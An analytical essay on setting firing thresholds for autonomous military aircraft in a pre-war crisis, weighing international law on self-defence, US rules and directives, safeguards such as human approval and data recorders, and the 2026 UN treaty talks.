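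Respondents advising the aircraft's government should also set its firing threshold for the following week. If the compensation argument is right, those who had just read about a missed attack would lower it. Researchers could measure the reduction and calculate how many more harmless drones would be shot down as a result.

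## What do the law and military rules require, and how can weapons be set for a crisis?

A commander who sets the firing threshold for the patrol over the islands must follow two sets of rules. International law limits when a state may use force before a war has begun. Military rules govern when the state's officers shoot, and an officer can break them by waiting too long as well as by firing too soon.

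Leys's 2020 study is the most detailed legal work on autonomous weapons in a crisis. He found only two earlier papers that seriously examined how such weapons affect the law on starting a war, although many lawyers had written about using them during one. Several of his conclusions are therefore one lawyer's arguments, which no court has tested.

### When may a state fire first?

Leys judges anticipatory self-defence by a test from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

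The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, whom Leys follows, separates this from two broader claims. A state may say that it acted pre-emptively, to stop a specific threat that it expected to become an attack soon, or preventively, against a serious threat whose time and place were unclear. The legal case for both is weaker. Firing on the drone over the islands might pass the *Caroline* test if the drone has locked on to the piloted fighter and is turning in to fire. It would not pass if the drone has spent three days photographing the patrol's routes, even if the photographs are for an attack next week.

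Governments seem to know that claiming self-defence before being attacked is risky. Lawyers often cite Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing near its border as the classic case of legitimate anticipatory self-defence. But Leys notes that Israel at first said it was responding to an Egyptian attack already under way.

The test will be harder for an uncrewed aircraft to pass than for a piloted one, because an uncrewed aircraft nearly always has another "choice of means". It can turn away, and if that fails, its owner can accept the loss, whereas nobody expects a pilot to accept being shot down.

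Leys finds support for applying the *Caroline* test to autonomous weapons in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. He argues that the same reasoning should cover both kinds of weapon because speed distinguishes both from other weapons. This part of his argument is weak because the court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons even if its survival were at stake, and losing a patrol aircraft does not threaten any state's survival.

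### Why does a mistaken claim of self-defence usually fail?

The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit a tanker under its protection and a mine damaged one of its frigates. It claimed self-defence. In the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the International Court of Justice held that a state claiming self-defence must prove the attack it was responding to, and that the test of whether force was necessary is "strict and objective". The United States had not proved its case, but it paid nothing because the court rejected Iran's claim on other grounds.

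Under a purely objective standard, the beliefs of the state that fired do not matter. Leys infers that a mistaken claim of self-defence, even a reasonable one, normally fails. In an earlier case brought by Nicaragua, the court had held that force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and a shot cannot be a necessary response to an attack that never happened. Leys accepts that some scholars would leave a state a little room for judgement about whether an attack had occurred.

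This is a demanding rule for a weapon that works with probabilities. If the patrol aircraft fires only when the probability of an attack is at least 0.95, and its estimates are sound, up to one shot in 20 will still hit something that was not attacking. On Leys's reading, each of those shots is unlawful, however carefully the engineers chose the threshold.

Leys expects autonomous weapons to push courts further towards the objective standard, because nobody can question a machine about what it believed. He thinks this would improve accountability, since a state that must prove its case afterwards has a reason to build weapons that record what they detect. If a person fired on a computer's advice, Leys would still let a court ask why that person trusted the advice.

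The law that applies within a war is more lenient than the law on starting one. Leys notes in a footnote that it permits killing by mistake if the attacker did their best to limit harm to civilians. If a weapon mistakes an airliner for a bomber during a war, its owner may have broken no rule, as long as the mistake was honest and reasonable and the commander took proper precautions. The same mistake the day before the war is an unlawful use of force. Leys adds that domestic law does not allow killing by mistake, but that is too broad. The criminal law of many countries excuses someone who reasonably but wrongly believed that they were under attack, so the law on starting a war is unusually strict in not excusing such mistakes.

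A government whose aircraft has fired by mistake might also argue that the firing was not an act of the state. It could blame the manufacturer or a hacker, or say that the aircraft had exceeded its authority. Leys does not endorse this argument, but he expects governments to be tempted by it. It is strongest if an outsider really had taken control. Otherwise it is unattractive, because the state's own forces armed and launched the aircraft, and a government that denies responsibility for its weapons also tells its rival that it cannot control them.

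Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for the harm its autonomous weapon did without accepting moral blame. She was writing about unintended atrocities, but Leys would extend the idea to mistaken self-defence, so that leaders could settle an incident with less political damage. Payment might make retaliation less likely, though it would not prevent a firing error.

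### Two disputed arguments about machines

Suppose the patrol aircraft shoots down a rival's piloted jet without an order. Leys argues that the rival may have no right to respond with force, because the UN Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs". In the *Nicaragua* case, the court held that sending armed bands into another country can be an armed attack but that supplying weapons to such bands is not. Leys reasons that if autonomous weapons count as weapons rather than fighters, what they do without a direct order might not be an armed attack either. He adds that the court has repeatedly suggested that laying naval mines is not an armed attack.

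Both steps can be challenged. The court was discussing weapons that a state gives to somebody else, but the patrol aircraft belongs to the state's own forces and flies under their instructions. The mine cases also support Leys's argument less strongly than he claims. In the passage of *Oil Platforms* that he quotes, the court did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough to justify self-defence.

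Leys expects scepticism and suggests two ways a court could avoid the result. It could ask how much damage the weapon did instead of whether people or machines did it. Or it could treat a minor clash as a commission did after the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, when it held that small border fights between infantry were not armed attacks, even if soldiers died. The state at fault would owe compensation, but its rival could not lawfully strike back. That ruling has critics, and a government that has just lost a pilot is unlikely to hold back because of a distinction between soldiers and equipment.

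The second argument starts from the rule that self-defence must be proportionate. If an attack threatens only the autonomous aircraft, and returning fire would endanger the attacker's crew, Leys thinks existing law may require the aircraft to hold fire. Governments use uncrewed weapons partly because they regard losing them as less serious than losing soldiers, and he sees no reason to leave this out of the law.

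Leys reached this point by considering Heather Roff's more radical argument that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons can never satisfy the requirement of proportionality. Because machines do not die, she expected a state using them to be slower to stop fighting, and she included all the foreseeable harm from the resulting escalation in her assessment. Leys rejects this as philosophy rather than law, because lawyers compare the force and damage on each side and do not keep recalculating throughout a war.

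His narrower version depends on that method of comparison. Many lawyers instead ask how much force it takes to stop the attack. Under that test, if only a missile will stop a piloted jet from destroying the aircraft, firing one could be proportionate even though a person may die to save a machine. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an experts' guide to the law on cyber operations, assumes that an attack on property can be an armed attack, though Leys complains that it does not explain why.

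If he is right, the law would forbid many unwise shots that would otherwise be lawful. It would still allow an aircraft to destroy an armed drone to save itself, because a drone has no crew to endanger.

### The duty to shoot back

Military rules, unlike international law, can penalise holding fire. The public part of the American standing rules of engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2005, gives every unit commander "the inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A captain who could have stopped an attack on her ship but held fire may therefore have failed in her duty, even though her country has broken no international law.

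Under the same rules, hostile intent is the threat of imminent force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean "immediate". This standard is looser than Webster's "no moment for deliberation", so an officer could comply with the rules of engagement and still fire too early to satisfy the *Caroline* test. When there is time, the rules also call for warning an approaching force and giving it a chance to withdraw.

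The duty is less clear for an aircraft with nobody aboard. Unit self-defence covers other American forces nearby, so it plainly includes the pilot flying beside the autonomous aircraft. A commander would find it easier to justify letting a rival destroy only the autonomous aircraft than failing to defend the pilot.

An obligation of this kind can make an officer's interests conflict with her government's. Suppose a government wants the threshold of 0.9 worked out earlier. If a captain expects a wrongful shot to do 20 units of harm to her ship and career, and a missed attack to do 80, her own threshold is 0.2. The US Navy disciplined the captain of the *Stark*, who did not fire, but not the captain of the *Vincennes*, who fired. With software, someone at least has to write the threshold down, so a superior can check it for such a gap.

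### What does the American directive cover?

The Department of Defense directive of January 2023 defines an unintended engagement as a use of force, so letting an attacker through does not count as one. Its definition of "failure" is broader and includes any inability of the system to perform as intended, which would cover a weapon that fails to shoot. But under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not achieving "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

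That phrase is the closest the directive comes to mentioning the hold-fire error. It treats holding fire as a harm to the mission but assigns nobody to measure it. A testing officer who followed the directive closely would search thoroughly for wrongful shots, but would look for missed attacks only if the mission objectives mentioned them. The directive also does not discuss crises or escalation. Leys had already criticised the 2012 version for ignoring the law on starting wars.

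The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that the department's policy never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify which levels are appropriate. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, which officials are most likely to claim in a crisis.

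Some defensive weapons are exempt from senior review if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment. One exemption covers the defence of crewed ships, aircraft and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous. Another covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles, without the condition about speed or number. The directive therefore treats weapons that protect machines at least as leniently as those that protect crews, whereas Leys's proposals favour treating them less leniently. The restriction to equipment may not help much, since a crewed fighter jet still counts as equipment.

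Two other provisions would be useful over the islands. Reviewers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, and operators must have displays that clearly show what the weapon is about to do. Such a display would have helped the crew whose Patriot fired when they put its launchers in ready status.

The January 2023 text may already be out of date, because the White House ordered a revision by 3 September 2026 and that deadline has passed. CSIS has urged the Pentagon to extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets for other weapons to strike. If a command program picks the drone as a target and a missile then hits it on the program's order, the firing threshold is in the program, and rules that cover only the missile would not apply to that threshold.

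American targeting doctrine has also moved towards less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors, and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. These statements are compatible if the official was describing current systems and the doctrine describes future ones.

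Officials do sometimes consider the risks of inaction. A newer memorandum directs those who approve counter-drone weapons to treat delay as an operational risk and to justify any refusal in writing, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the official announcement. But the memorandum covers getting weapons to units and does not change the rules for firing them.

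### Weapons free, tight and hold

Air-defence commanders already adjust how readily their units fire, using three standard orders:

- **Weapons free:** units may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile.
- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

The orders resemble three settings of the firing threshold. Suppose a battery tracks 100 aircraft and identifies 60 as friendly or civilian and 5 as hostile, leaving 35 unidentified. Under weapons free, it may fire at the 5 hostile aircraft and the 35 unidentified ones. Under weapons tight, it may fire only at the 5 hostile aircraft. Under weapons hold, it may fire at none unless one attacks or a commander orders a shot.

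Moving from free to tight raises the standard of proof, so it reduces shots at misidentified aircraft but lets more attackers through. Moving from tight to hold also changes the basis for firing from what an aircraft is to what it is doing. In a crisis, only what an aircraft is doing can justify a shot. A weapon under a tight order could identify every aircraft correctly and still start a war if its programmers had entered the rival's whole air force as hostile.

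Weapons hold is therefore the natural order for a patrol in a crisis, but it has an exception for self-defence. Someone must decide how certain it has to be that an attack has begun before the aircraft may fire under that exception, and whom the exception protects. A crew can settle both questions by judgement and training during the patrol, but for an autonomous aircraft they must be settled before takeoff.

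### What does each safeguard cost?

Leys proposes safeguards for autonomous weapons in a crisis, and others are already in use or under discussion. Nearly all of them reduce firing errors, but most also cause the weapons to miss more attacks.

| Measure | Firing errors | Hold-fire errors |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each shot | Fewer, if she has time to check | More, if attacks outpace her |
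| Limits of area and time | Fewer | More, beyond the limits |
| Defensive setting when contact is lost | Fewer | More, and an enemy can cause them |
| Absorbing the first blow | Fewer | More, mostly costing machines |
| Data recorder | Little direct effect | More, if the weapon must transmit before firing |
| Hotline | Fewer, if states announce patrols in advance | Little direct effect |

**Human approval.** A supervisor's value depends on how much time she has. The sceptical supervisor from the earlier example rejects 90% of false alarms and 10% of real attacks. If she reviews every alarm from the original sensor and has enough time, the share of harmless contacts that the weapon shoots at falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the share of attacks it stops also falls, from 95% to about 86%. Raising the software's threshold to reach the same 0.1% without her would reduce the share of attacks stopped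 to 81%, so she improves on the software alone.

But if 30% of alarms leave the supervisor no time to answer, and the weapon holds fire whenever she does not answer, the patrol stops only 60% of attacks. With a stricter threshold and no supervisor, it could stop about 78% with the same number of wrongful shots. For fast missiles, a carefully set machine may therefore make fewer errors of both kinds than a machine with a hurried supervisor.

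The American directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for new instructions. These limits reduce firing errors partly by reducing the number of encounters. At the 0.1% risk per encounter used earlier, cutting a patrol from 500 encounters to 100 lowers the chance of at least one wrongful shot from 39% to about 10%. The drawback is that an opponent who learns where the boundary is can attack from just outside it.

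Leys offers two safeguards for weapons that can no longer reach their commanders. The first is a switch that signals whether a war is going on. Very low frequency radio carries too little data to steer a submersible but enough to send that signal. In wartime, the submersible could attack enemy warships. After a signal that the war had stopped, it could fire only if a ship posed a threat immediate enough to meet the *Caroline* test. The submersible could also use the link to report being attacked.

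The second is a timer for when even that link fails. If the weapon goes a set period, say 72 hours, without confirmation that the war is continuing, it returns to its peacetime setting, in which it stays alert and can defend itself but does not hunt. In Leys's submersible scenario, a 72-hour timer would have saved the Chinese cruiser but also stopped the hunting for most of the two weeks before the ceasefire.

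Leys accepts that such weapons might be too passive, which would benefit the enemy. He answers that wrongly holding fire breaks no law and calms a conflict, while wrongly firing may break the law and escalate the conflict. He is right about the law, but his strategic claim assumes that an enemy will not exploit the pause. An enemy that knows about the timer has a reason to jam the radio and wait three days. Leys says less about this than about hacking, where he argues that a military unable to secure basic communications would probably lose anyway.

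The default is easier to choose in a crisis, because war has not begun and the weapon should already be on its peacetime setting. But losing contact may be the first sign that war has begun.

Leys's boldest rule is that a swarm should not fire in anticipatory self-defence unless human life is at risk. In his example, a missile battery's radar locks on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm calculates that a missile would destroy 5% to 10% of its aircraft. The swarm may dodge, but it may not fire at the missile or the launcher until the missile has exploded. Waiting lets the owner prove that the attack happened, lets the swarm match its response to the damage, and may give a person time to step in.

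He thinks the military disadvantage is small, and it may be if the first strike destroys 10% of the swarm. If it destroys 70%, the disadvantage is much larger, and a patrol of one aircraft can't respond at all once that aircraft is destroyed. An opponent who knows that the swarm will wait also has a strong incentive to make the first strike as large as possible.

The rule could also permit unlawful retaliation. Self-defence must be necessary, and destroying the battery may not be necessary once the missile has exploded and the battery has stopped firing. The swarm should therefore fire back only if the attack is continuing, which it must again determine from sensor data. The rule also does not prevent every lawful but unwise shot, since a swarm still under attack may fire back at a politically disastrous moment.

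Over the islands, the exception for human life would often override the rule, because the autonomous aircraft flies beside a pilot and may be unable to tell whether the drone is aiming at it or at her. Flying further from the pilot would make the rule easier to apply but leave her less protected.

**Data recorders.** Leys calls his fourth safeguard the "orange box" rule, after the colour of airliners' flight recorders. Before firing in anticipatory self-defence, a weapon should save all its data on the decision and send as much as possible to a friendly system. The record would help the weapon's owner meet the burden of proof, or show that a hacker or a decoy had caused the shot. Nearby weapons could also compare the data with their own observations to detect a weapon that an enemy had taken over.

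A recorder makes a firing error easier to explain but no less likely. A strict rule that an aircraft must transmit before it fires can cause hold-fire errors, because a jammed aircraft could not fire. A sensible version would let the aircraft store the record when it has no link and send it later. Transmitting may also reveal a stealthy weapon's location. Leys also admits that the stored data may not fully explain why the software fired.

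A hotline is too slow to affect the aircraft's choice, which takes a few seconds. It can help before a patrol, if the two militaries tell each other where they will fly, and afterwards, when one government wants to explain a shot and the other wants to know whether more are coming. This can make an error less likely to escalate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. But a hotline works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. The incidents agreement that Horowitz proposes could not force a government to answer either.

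### One patrol, two settings

Suppose an autonomous aircraft guards a crewed ship near the islands on Monday and patrols alone on Tuesday, when no person is within reach of an attack. Its sensor and software are the same on both days. On Monday it uses the firing threshold worked out earlier for a weapon guarding a ship, and on Tuesday it uses the one for a weapon guarding only itself.

| | Guarding a crewed ship | Protecting only itself |
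|---|---|---|
| **Fires when the probability of attack exceeds** | 0.13 | Never fires by itself |
| **Before an attack lands** | May fire close to the ship | Dodges, records and reports |
| **After a hit** | May fire if the attack continues | Waits for a person to decide |
| **If contact is lost** | Goes on defending the ship | Flies home |

Choosing Tuesday's setting means accepting the loss of the aircraft in return for almost no risk of starting a fight. Justifying that choice requires no legal theory about machines, because a weapon that does not fire cannot use disproportionate force.

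Monday's threshold of 0.13 does the least expected harm, but it is open to legal and military objections. If 1 contact in 1,000 is an attack, a weapon with the original sensor would fail to fire on about 23% of attacks and would shoot at about 1 harmless contact in 1,700. About 44% of its shots would hit something harmless, and on Leys's reading of the law, every one of those shots would be unlawful. A captain would dislike the setting because of the attacks it lets through.

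Confining automatic fire to a small zone around the ship can reduce both errors, which no adjustment of the threshold can do. Navies already use close-in guns this way. Few harmless objects fly fast and straight at a warship from two kilometres away, so the base rate of attacks is much higher among objects that do. Suppose half of them are attacks and the sensor works as well in the zone as elsewhere. With the same threshold of 0.13, the weapon would then miss under 1% of the attacks that enter the zone, and only about 6% of its shots would hit something harmless.

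A weapon limited to this zone has only one or two chances to stop an attacker, because it holds fire until the attacker is two kilometres away. Missiles launched from further out must also be slow enough or few enough for the gun to stop. A ship facing a large salvo would need to start shooting sooner, on worse evidence, or let a person order fire at longer range.

The encounter over the islands has elements of both patrols. While the fighter is alongside, the aircraft is protecting a pilot, so something like Monday's setting applies. When she turns for home, the aircraft should switch to Tuesday's setting. If the switch depends on a message that a rival can jam, the aircraft may keep defending a pilot who has left or stop defending one who is still there. An aircraft that can detect the fighter with its own sensors could switch without a message, but those sensors could be wrong about whether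 the fighter is there.

### What did the 2026 treaty talks decide?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted finished by the end of 2026.

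Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria and five other states had formally proposed opening treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so one objection was enough to block the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian complaints about procedure had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings earlier that week. A month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

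Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, but had not settled its legal status. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article relaying The Washington Post, describes the concessions behind that agreement. It reports that in a closed session in September, the American and Russian delegations had several provisions removed from the draft over about 15 hours. The deleted text would have required AI systems to act predictably and reliably, and a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike. The account comes from three unnamed sources.

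Of the reported provisions, the requirement for a human check would have affected the aircraft over the islands most, because the aircraft could no longer have fired on its own. The check would have reduced wrongful shots but increased failures to fire at fast attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross still wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. A ban on unpredictable weapons might keep some weapons out of a crisis, but a ban on targeting people would not stop the patrol from shooting at a drone.

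These press accounts of the talks describe a debate about civilians, accountability and human control, and none mentions a provision on escalation between states. Leys examined the American, Russian and Chinese papers submitted to the expert group in 2017 and 2018 and found that none of the three countries' papers addressed the law on starting a war, although China argued that autonomous weapons would make wars easier to begin. Part of the reason for the gap is that the convention exists to limit suffering and indiscriminate harm in war. Two rivals could agree on rules for their patrols without the other 126 parties, as the American and Soviet navies did in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement.
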